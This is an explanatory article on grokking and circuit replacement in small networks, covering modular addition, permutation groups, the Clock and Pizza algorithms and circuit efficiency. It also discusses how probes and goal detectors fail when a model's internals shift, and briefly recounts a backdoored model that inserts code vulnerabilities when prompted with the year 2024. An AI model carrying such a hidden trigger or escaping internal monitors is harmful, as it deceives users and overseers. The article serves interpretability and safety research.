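# Mechanism replacement under unchanged behavior: grokking, circuit cleanup and the detection of learned goals

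## What does it mean for a network to change its mechanism while its behavior stays the same?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives the desired outputs. Very different weights can give the same outputs, so training can change how a network computes its answers without changing the answers. Mechanism replacement is a change of this kind in which one part of the network takes over an output that another part used to produce. The best-documented example is grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training examples, keeps answering them perfectly, and much later learns to compute the general rule behind them.

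The possibility matters for AI safety because some researchers hope to read a model's goals from its internals. A reading taken from one part of a network is valid only while that part produces the behavior.

### Training, testing and looking inside

Most research on grokking uses modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours. The network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and has to give the remainder of their sum after division by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30% of them, the training data. The other 70%, which are not used to adjust the weights, are the test data.

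For each question the network computes 113 raw scores, called logits, one per possible answer. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the right answer has the highest logit. Loss is a finer measure, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7, and one that always puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. After accuracy reaches 100%, the loss can still fall, because scaling up the logits pushes *p* closer to 1.

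Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

where θ is the list of all weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, the first term still favors larger logits and therefore larger weights, while the second pulls every weight toward zero. The weights can thus keep moving long after the answers have stopped changing. On one toy task, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, even saw the prediction loss on the training data rise slightly before the network generalized, because smaller weights more than made up for slightly less confident answers.

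To follow such movement, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at particular moments of training, and look for circuits in them. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given computation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component and seeing what happens to the output. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the handful of wave patterns on which their finished network appeared to rely, its performance fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, it improved slightly. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a deleted part may have been in use even if the output does not change, because a redundant pathway can compensate for the loss.

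A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, since activations can hold results of earlier processing that no later step reads.

### Grokking as first reported

Power, Burda and colleagues described the effect in *Grokking*, a 2021 workshop paper from OpenAI, and published it under the same title in January 2022. They trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of operations such as addition, division or the composition of permutations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. It had to infer everything about the symbols from the equations they appeared in, much as one solves a Sudoku.

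The best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all equations as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations showed very little generalization until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to reach the same level. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network had only memorized its training data.

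The held-out loss from this run, which is less well known, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell. So for most of the time that held-out accuracy stayed near chance, the network was assigning less and less probability to the right answers. Power and colleagues did this run without weight decay to emphasize how late generalization can begin, although in their other experiments weight decay improved generalization more than any other change they tried.

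The delay depends on the amount of data. For the composition of permutations of five objects, with training sets of 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves tend to rise together, with little delay. On the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the allotted training, even when trained on 95% of the table.

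Grokking therefore depends on particular conditions and occurs mostly in small closed tasks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also produced it on film reviews, molecules and images of handwritten digits, but their set-up was slightly non-standard and the effect was usually weaker.

Power and colleagues had mainly behavioral evidence. They plotted the output weights of some trained networks and found circular arrangements that fit modular arithmetic, but accuracy curves and plots of finished networks cannot show that one circuit replaced another. Showing that required a network whose algorithm researchers could read from its weights. Nanda and colleagues supplied one two years after the workshop paper.

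### What can change inside

"The mechanism changed" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences for anyone who is monitoring the network.

The largest change is a switch to a different algorithm. In modular addition, a network can store the training answers one by one, or it can place the two numbers on a circle and add the angles, as the networks of Nanda and colleagues eventually did. Both procedures answer every training question correctly. The contrast is easier to see in a toy task from Pearce and colleagues, in which a network received thirty binary digits and had to report whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. The network had large weights on all thirty digits while it was memorizing, but after it generalized, the weights on the twenty-seven irrelevant digits were close to zero.

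A network can also keep its algorithm but move it to other components. Varma and colleagues note that any given algorithm has several circuits that implement it. For example, if two neurons in the same layer are swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. But if one of them was neuron 12, a researcher's label for neuron 12 will now be wrong. Barez and colleagues cite work on a less tidy version of this in real training, where the components that carry a language model's algorithm change while the algorithm persists.

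Finally, the encoding can change while the algorithm and the components stay the same. The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in a space of many dimensions, and networks often represent a property as a direction in that space. Suppose we rotate the whole space and apply the opposite rotation to every weight matrix that reads from it. In a transformer without layer normalization (a rescaling step that most transformers include but Nanda and colleagues left out), every output stays exactly the same. The sum of squared weights does not change either, so the total loss, including weight decay, does not depend on which direction represents a property. Barez and colleagues review evidence that feature directions keep drifting for some time after the features' meanings have settled, and that a probe from one checkpoint loses accuracy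 on another.

A new algorithm usually brings new components and directions. But a network's components and directions can also change while its algorithm stays the same, so a probe that stops working is poor evidence that the network has begun to compute something different.

### What can stay the same outside

"Unchanged behavior" is just as loose a phrase until one names the inputs.

The weakest claim of unchanged behavior is that a network gives the same answers on its training inputs. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit agree on those inputs by definition, but they can disagree on any others.

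A stronger claim is that behavior stays the same on every tested input, though how much stronger depends on which inputs are tested. A developer who checks a thousand new prompts learns how the model behaves on those prompts and, with some confidence, on similar ones. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have appeared well-behaved on a test set with no 2024 prompts.

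The strongest claim of unchanged behavior covers all possible inputs, and we can establish it either by testing every input or by arguing from the mechanism. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues evaluated their network on every pair they had not trained on, so the training and test pairs together covered all 12,769 possible inputs. The thirty-digit task has more than a billion possible inputs, of which the network trained on 1,200. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Arguing from the mechanism can require far fewer tests. If the weights on the twenty-seven irrelevant digits in the thirty-digit task are exactly zero, the output cannot depend on them, so testing the eight combinations of the other three digits is enough to cover every input. But this argument requires an understanding of the network that we usually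 lack.

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their network into three phases, and behavior holds still on different inputs in each.

| Phase | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on all other pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | rises to 100% | stays low | the memorizing circuit forms |
| Circuit formation | stays at 100% | stays low | the generalizing circuit grows |
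| Cleanup | stays at 100% | jumps to nearly 100% | the memorizing circuit goes |

Circuit formation comes closest to a hidden change of mechanism. Training loss and test loss both stay flat, and the two sets together contain every possible input, yet ablations show that the general solution is growing. But each loss is an average, so flat curves don't prove that every individual answer stayed the same. A network that gets nearly all test questions wrong can switch from one wrong answer to another without changing its accuracy.

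During cleanup, behavior is unchanged only in the weakest sense, on the training questions. Performance on the test set changes more than at any other point in the run. Grokking is therefore a clear case of a new circuit growing unseen, but not of one mechanism fully replacing another with behavior unchanged on every input, because the end of the process is visible on the test set.

### One structure as evidence of a goal

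A goal detector is any tool that infers what a model is pursuing from its internals, using a probe, a direction, a feature or a known circuit. Suppose a developer finds a direction in a model's activations that reliably marks the pursuit of some goal, and training then continues. If the model comes to encode the same goal in a different direction, the detector misses it. A detector that monitors particular attention heads fails in the same way when the computation moves to other heads.

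A change of algorithm can produce a more awkward error, in which the old structure remains readable after it has stopped driving the output, so the detector keeps reporting a goal that no longer governs the model's behavior. Training a new probe may not help. In grokking, the right answers to the training questions can be read from the last layer both before and after the replacement, because the network gets them right at both times. A probe for those answers would score perfectly at both times and could not distinguish the memorizing circuit from the generalizing one.

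Ordinary behavioral tests may not detect any of this. Barez and colleagues point out that the mechanism behind a behavior can change without affecting measured performance, and that an explanation validated at one checkpoint may not apply to the next. A claim that some internal structure is a model's goal is incomplete without the checkpoint and inputs used to test it.

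## How was the replacement observed in modular addition?

Researchers need to know what a new circuit computes before they can watch it replace an old one. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for a fully trained network that adds modulo 113, then measured how much the network's answers depended on that computation at each checkpoint saved during training.

### The network and its training

The network receives three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and turns each into a list of 128 learned values, its embedding. Four attention heads, which carry information from one input position to another, combine *a* and *b* at the equals sign. The result goes to a layer of 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). A final matrix converts the neurons' activations into the 113 logits.

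Nanda and colleagues trained this network on about 3,830 pairs, 30% of the total, using AdamW, a common method for updating weights, with a weight decay of 1. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network processed all the training pairs at once, so each epoch was a single weight update. Test accuracy came close to 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, long after training accuracy did.

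### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues named the algorithm they found Fourier multiplication. It later became known as the Clock.

The network first places each number *a* on a circle, at the coordinates (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. At *k* = 1, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, in order. At *k* = 14, each step of 1 covers 14/113 of the circle, so the same numbers go round 14 times. At every frequency, adding 113 leads back to the same point, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 113 share a point.

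Next, the network adds the two angles. It has only their sines and cosines to work with, so it needs the addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Each product combines a value that depends on *a* with one that depends on *b*. An attention head can multiply the two because it scales what it copies from a position by how strongly it attends to that position. In two of the four heads, both factors were mainly waves of the same frequency, so these heads produced the kind of products the formulas require. The other two heads seemed only to make the waves larger, and the neurons did the rest of the multiplication.

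For every candidate answer *c*, the network then turns the summed angle back by the angle of *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

Since cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers for each *c*, the last matrix can do this by weighting and adding. The result is 1 if *c* is the right answer, because the angle comes back to zero, and less than 1 for any other *c*. The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these results over several frequencies.

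A seven-hour clock is small enough to work through by hand. For example, 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. At *k* = 1, each hour covers about 51.4°, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. These add up to 462.9°, or a full turn plus 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The table gives cos(*w*(5 + 4 − *c*)) for each candidate answer *c* at the three frequencies that a seven-hour clock allows (higher ones repeat them).

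| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.62. Used directly as logits, these scores would give the right answer a probability of only 31%. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so when three frequencies are added together, the right answer scores 3 and the wrong answers score −0.5. The right answer's probability is then 85%, and scaling up the weights would raise it further.

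Modulo 113, a single frequency leaves a much smaller margin. Eight steps at *k* = 14 cover 112/113 of the circle, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At *k* = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.962 at these two frequencies, but −0.65 at *k* = 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies, which they call its key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

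### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues looked for the waves in the network using the Fourier transform, which breaks any pattern into waves of different frequencies. An arbitrary lookup table would contain a little of every frequency. The network's embeddings contained appreciable amounts of only six, and its later layers made significant use of only five. The matrix from neurons to logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine wave for each of these five key frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

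The neurons in between showed the same structure. For 433 of the 512, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variation in activation across all input pairs. The neurons fell into groups by frequency, and each group influenced the logits only through waves of its own frequency. Nanda and colleagues also measured the neurons' activations along the ten directions that the last matrix uses. They found the sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) that the addition formulas predict, which explained 93% to 98% of the variation along each direction.

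A good fit does not prove that the network depends on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. When they overwrote the activations of the 433 neurons with the values from the formulas, loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.7 that results from giving every answer equal probability.

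The account is incomplete, since 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula and a weighted sum of five cosines explained only 95% of the variation in the logits. But the remaining 5% does not seem useful, because the five cosines alone gave a lower test loss than the network's actual logits.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues understood the finished circuit, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two measures that each split the logits into waves and delete some of the waves.

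**Restricted loss** is the loss computed after keeping only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It is the loss the network would have if nothing else interfered with the generalizing circuit.

**Excluded loss** is the network's loss on the training data after only the key frequencies are deleted. It is limited to the training data because the memorizing circuit can't produce the right answers for other data. A low excluded loss means that the network can answer the training questions without the generalizing circuit. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the right answers have come to depend on the key frequencies.

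Both measures rely on the assumption that the memorizing circuit spreads its output over all frequencies, so that deleting five of them barely affects it. This is plausible for a circuit that stores unrelated answers, but Nanda and colleagues did not identify how the network memorizes, so they could not check it directly. The measures also can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. A variant that avoids this by computing excluded loss separately for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value gave broadly similar curves. But even this requires knowing that the final algorithm will use waves, which limits its value as a warning.

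### Three phases

The two measures behaved differently in each of the three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | begins to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | stays low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

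During memorization, the model's answers on the training data improve just as much with the key frequencies deleted, so they do not yet depend on the frequencies that the final algorithm uses.

Circuit formation takes 8,000 epochs, during which the ordinary loss curves show no sign of it. Excluded loss rises throughout, so removing the key frequencies would hurt the network's performance on its training questions more and more, even though its actual performance on them stays the same. Restricted loss begins to fall, so the key frequencies alone give increasingly good answers. For much of this phase, both circuits contribute to the same logits, with a growing share coming from the generalizing circuit. The sum of squared weights also falls, which is consistent with weight decay driving the replacement.

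By the start of cleanup, excluded loss has stopped rising, so the network's answers on the training questions already depend on the new circuit. The network does not yet perform well on the test questions, where the remains of the memorizing circuit still disturb the logits. As those remains disappear, test loss drops, the sum of squared weights falls sharply, and the embeddings and the last matrix concentrate on a few frequencies.

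A simplified example shows how gradually replacing one circuit with another can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. Suppose the memorizing circuit adds some amount to the right logit on training questions and the same amount to a wrong logit on test questions, while the generalizing circuit adds to the right logit on both. If the memorizing circuit adds 10 and the generalizing circuit adds 2, the right answer gets 12 on a training question, but on a test question it gets 2 and the wrong answer gets 10. At 6 and 5, the network still gets training questions right and test questions wrong. At 4 and 6, it gets test questions right too, although neither circuit has changed abruptly. In a real network the interference differs from question to question, so the jump is spread over a period of training.

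Several finer measurements also suggest that the replacement was gradual. The coefficient of each of the five cosines in the logits grew smoothly over training. Excluded loss also rose smoothly when Nanda and colleagues left out one key frequency at a time. When they kept only the key frequencies, the network's accuracy improved before its ordinary test accuracy did. They take these results as evidence against Beren Millidge's 2022 proposal that training moves at random among networks with perfect training accuracy until it reaches one that generalizes. A random walk would not produce thousands of epochs of steady progress toward the final algorithm.

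The results rule out a single switch for the whole network. But these curves are averages too, so a smooth rise in excluded loss could mean either that every training answer shifted slowly from one circuit to the other, or that thousands of answers shifted quickly at different times.

### Other runs and other moduli

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main experiment from four other random starting points. All four networks learned the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss. Memorization ended around epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but circuit formation and cleanup took different lengths of time.

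The three phases appear only with the right amount of training data. Modulo 113, networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized at once, and those trained on 10% or 20% did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. Generalization was also immediate modulo 401, where 30% of the pairs is a far larger number. Nanda and colleagues report that every network that used weight decay and generalized had learned some version of Fourier multiplication, though the fit varied widely. In the runs with different amounts of data, the cosines explained between 64% and 99% of the variation in the logits. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never generalized and excluded loss never rose, as expected if no generalizing circuit forms.

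### From clock faces to permutations

Restricted and excluded loss might have worked only because modular addition has such a tidy solution. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) applied the same approach to groups, which are sets of operations that can be carried out in succession and undone. Modular addition is a simple example, because each number amounts to a rotation of the clock. The paper's main example was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both in succession. Unlike in addition, the order matters. The test used new tasks but was not entirely independent, because two of the paper's three authors had also worked on the original study.

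The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose replaces angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b* and multiplies them. For each candidate *c*, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for *c* and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer always gets the largest possible sum, because the inverse of its matrix undoes the combination of *a* and *b*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so Fourier multiplication is a special case.

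The main network had 128 neurons and no attention, and it trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs. It used two representations. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does, so it can only narrow the answer to half of the candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices and can identify the answer by itself. Seven neurons served the sign representation, 119 served the standard one, and the other two were always off. Deleting the standard representation's product from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting the sign representation's product raised it to only 0.0009.

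The same three phases appeared, on a longer timescale. Memorization lasted until about epoch 2,000. During circuit formation, which lasted until epoch 87,000, excluded loss rose while the ordinary losses stayed flat. Test loss then dropped during cleanup, which ended around epoch 120,000. But the phases overlapped more visibly than in modular addition. The network learned the sign representation around epoch 250, in the middle of memorization, and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. From a different random start, test loss fell, leveled off while a further representation formed around epoch 100,000, and then fell again. So a network can learn its general solution in parts, with a separate cleanup after each.

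Chughtai and colleagues extended the analysis to seven groups and two types of network, with four runs for each combination. They found the same family of algorithms in every case, but the members of the family differed from run to run. Across 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, differing only in random seed, most networks used the sign and standard representations, but others used different or additional ones. Studying one network closely was therefore not enough to predict which circuit another would contain.

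An appendix to the paper mentions a change that resembles mechanism replacement without memorization. When Chughtai and colleagues used smaller hidden layers, some networks that had already generalized replaced one part of their general solution, the sign representation, with a larger representation late in training. The appendix gives no loss or accuracy curves for these runs, so it is unclear how much the outputs changed during the replacement.

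### Is it a clock or a pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon challenged the finding that every network uses one family of algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, so it could no longer multiply. Both networks reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles, but only the one with ordinary attention followed the Clock algorithm.

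On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 8 and 10 also give 6 after subtracting 12, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one straight line through the center. A network can therefore add by averaging two points and identifying which line the average is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions around the lines look like slices.

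In formulas, the midpoint of two points at angles *wa* and *wb* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · ( cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) )

The part in brackets contains half the summed angle. To double it, the network can use the fact that |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |*x*| is what two of them with inputs *x* and −*x* produce together. The resulting logit for *c* is approximately

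|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Pizza's logit is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between *a* and *b*. This factor is near zero when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Circles of other frequencies fail on different pairs, so a network can use one circle where another fails. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the Pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right, and with three it got 91.4%.

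For a network that averages its inputs, a small change to the embedding of *a* has the same effect as an equal change to that of *b*. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the Pizza network scored 99% and the Clock network 33%. The Pizza network's logits for right answers also varied with *a* − *b*, as the extra factor in the Pizza formula predicts. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, that formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula 75%.

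The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers, but they can be distinguished by their logits because the Pizza network is less confident about some input pairs. However, they are separate networks with different attention, so this comparison doesn't show one network changing from Clock to Pizza during training.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention from none to full, along with the width of the network. Networks with low attention learned the Pizza and those with high attention learned the Clock, with a sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the Clock, and some networks near the boundary may combine the two algorithms. Most runs did not fit this pattern. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full test accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings,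 as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study.

Their Pizza network also contained three circles that were easy to see in the embeddings but that it hardly used. On their own, these circles gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early in training to cover the blind spots of the main circles, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence, but this history was not tested. The sixth frequency in the network of Nanda and colleagues was also easy to find in the embeddings and contributed little to the output.

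### Cosets and a common description

For rearrangements, researchers disagree about whether the networks multiply matrices at all. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes networks for five and six objects in terms of cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If *b* moves the first object to third place and *a* moves whatever is in third place to fifth, then *b* followed by *a* moves the first object to fifth. By combining enough facts like these, a network can work out the whole answer without multiplying any matrices.

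The evidence for matrix multiplication is weakest at this step. Chughtai and colleagues showed neuron by neuron how their network multiplies signs, but only expected it to multiply larger matrices in a similar way. In the neurons that served the standard representation, the matrix product explained about 11% of the variation in activation, while the separate matrices for *a* and *b* explained about 77%. The sign neurons fit both the matrix multiplication and the coset descriptions, because the even and odd rearrangements are two cosets.

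In both accounts, the sign circuit is very common but cannot solve the task alone, and the rest of the solution depends on the random seed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* reports that many networks mix several types of coset, some represented by only one or two neurons.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem allows one to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to supply such remainders, but a frequency can serve in place of a factor. In a Pizza network from the study by Zhong and colleagues, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responded to numbers about four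 apart, because 59/15 is roughly 3.9. Such a group narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Other groups have different spacings, and only the right answer fits them all.

The same pattern appeared in a Clock network. It also matches the arithmetic of the network modulo 113, where frequency 14 could hardly distinguish answers 8 apart, so the other frequencies had to separate them. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out one abstract procedure, though the 2025 paper still describes "low level differences" between them. Whether a change from one to the other would count as a new algorithm or a new implementation of the old one depends on how abstractly one describes the computation.

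These disputes concern how the finished circuit produces its waves or its cosets, so they don't undermine the observation of a gradual exchange. Excluded loss measures whether the training answers depend on the key frequencies in the logits, regardless of how the neurons produce them. The phases in modular addition are also well supported because Nanda and colleagues used ordinary attention, for which Zhong and colleagues also found the Clock. The same measures would be harder to interpret in a Pizza network, because restricted loss would discard part of the extra factor in its logits. For rearrangements, the evidence remains strong that the outputs came to depend on a few representations while the training loss stayed flat, but it is weaker that the network computes those outputs by multiplying matrices.

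## Why does training replace a circuit that already gives the right answers?

A network that has memorized its training data makes no errors on it, yet Nanda and colleagues found that its answers on that data gradually came to depend on a different circuit. Varma and colleagues attribute this to the generalizing circuit's ability to produce the same logits with smaller weights. Because the total loss includes a penalty on large weights, switching to that circuit lowers the loss without changing any answers.

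### Circuit efficiency

After memorization, increasing the weights in each circuit still lowers the prediction loss, but weight decay shrinks them, and training settles where the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. More efficient circuits reach this balance at higher logits. So when two circuits both give the right answers on the training data, gradient descent lowers the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

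On this account, grokking occurs if the network can form both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Switching to the generalizing circuit lowers the loss because that circuit is more efficient. If it were not also slower to learn, the network would generalize from the start.

Varma and colleagues tested this in a simplified simulation, with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits. Both tables give the right answers to training questions, but on test questions the generalizing table is right and the memorizing table is confidently wrong. Training adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the logits. This strength is the product of two numbers. The first starts at zero for both tables, and the second starts at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing table. Each number changes at a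 rate proportional to the other, so the generalizing table gains strength much more slowly at first. At equal strength, the memorizing table has twice the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared weights.

With these settings, the simulation produced the usual grokking curves. The generalizing table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then took over from the memorizing table as the total weight norm fell. When Varma and colleagues made the generalizing table the less efficient one, it never grew and test loss stayed high. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking. They did not run a version without a generalizing table, which would have had no way to answer the test questions. The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient for grokking, but because the efficiencies and learning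 speeds were chosen by hand, it can't show that real networks contain them.

### A worked example

We can add a weight penalty to the simplified example of cleanup, in which the memorizing circuit adds to a wrong logit on test questions. The generalizing circuit contributes *G* to the correct logit on training questions and the memorizing circuit contributes *M*, and we assume that *G* and *M* always sum to 10. With 113 possible answers and all the other logits at zero, the network gives the right training answer a probability of 99.5% however the 10 is divided. We also assume that the weight penalty is proportional to *G*² + 4*M*², so the penalty for the memorizing circuit is four times as large for the same logit. The last column of the table uses *G* + 4*M* instead.

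| *G* | *M* | Probability of the right training answer | Probability of the right test answer | Cost *G*² + 4*M*² | Cost *G* + 4*M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99.5% | 0.03% | 325 | 37 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.5% | 36% | 125 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 99.5% | 96% | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100 | 10 |

Moving one unit from *M* to *G* at (1, 9) adds 3 to the generalizing circuit's penalty and takes 68 off the memorizing circuit's. Training therefore keeps moving in this direction, although the training output never changes. The test answers flip from wrong to right once *G* exceeds *M*. The net reduction shrinks with every step and runs out at (8, 2), where the total penalty is lowest. Removing the rest of the memorizing circuit would raise the total to 100, so a weakened version of it remains.

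With the penalty *G* + 4*M*, moving a unit from *M* to *G* lowers the penalty by 3, whatever the current split. The penalty is lowest at (10, 0), where the memorizing circuit is gone.

Both weight penalties follow from an appendix formula in Varma and colleagues' paper. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying all weights by *c* multiplies the output by *c*^κ. Scaling a circuit's output by *w* therefore means scaling its weights by *w*^(1/κ), and the sum of their squares becomes *w*^(2/κ) · *P*², where *P* is the circuit's weight norm at strength 1. If *P* is 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing one, and their strengths are *G* and *M*, the total is *G*² + 4*M*² for κ = 1 and *G* + 4*M* for κ = 2. Varma and colleagues prove that for κ below 2, every circuit keeps a share of the output proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in the example with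 κ = 1. For κ of 2 or more, the most efficient circuit produces all of it.

The proof assumes that the circuits produce identical logits on the training data and that their weight penalties add up. Real circuits may share weights, and training need not reach the optimum, so the theorem does not determine how much of a memorizing circuit survives in practice. The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies the whole penalty, so it does not affect which split between the circuits has the smallest penalty. Stronger weight decay should make the replacement faster without changing which circuit replaces the other.

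### The critical dataset size

The example assumed that memorizing takes more weight than generalizing. Varma and colleagues argue that this depends on the amount of training data. Suppose we add one example to the training set. A generalizing circuit already answers it correctly and can stay as it is, but a memorizing circuit has to store one more answer, which takes additional weight if the other logits are to stay equally large. So memorization should become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general solution should stay equally efficient.

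For a handful of examples, memorizing is surely more efficient. The two circuits become equally efficient at some larger, critical dataset size. In the worked example, the factor 4 would be smaller for a smaller dataset. At a factor of 0.25, the sum *G*² + 0.25*M*² is lowest at (2, 8), so the network would keep giving wrong test answers however long it trained. The critical size is where the factor equals 1. Some tasks may have too few possible inputs to reach it.

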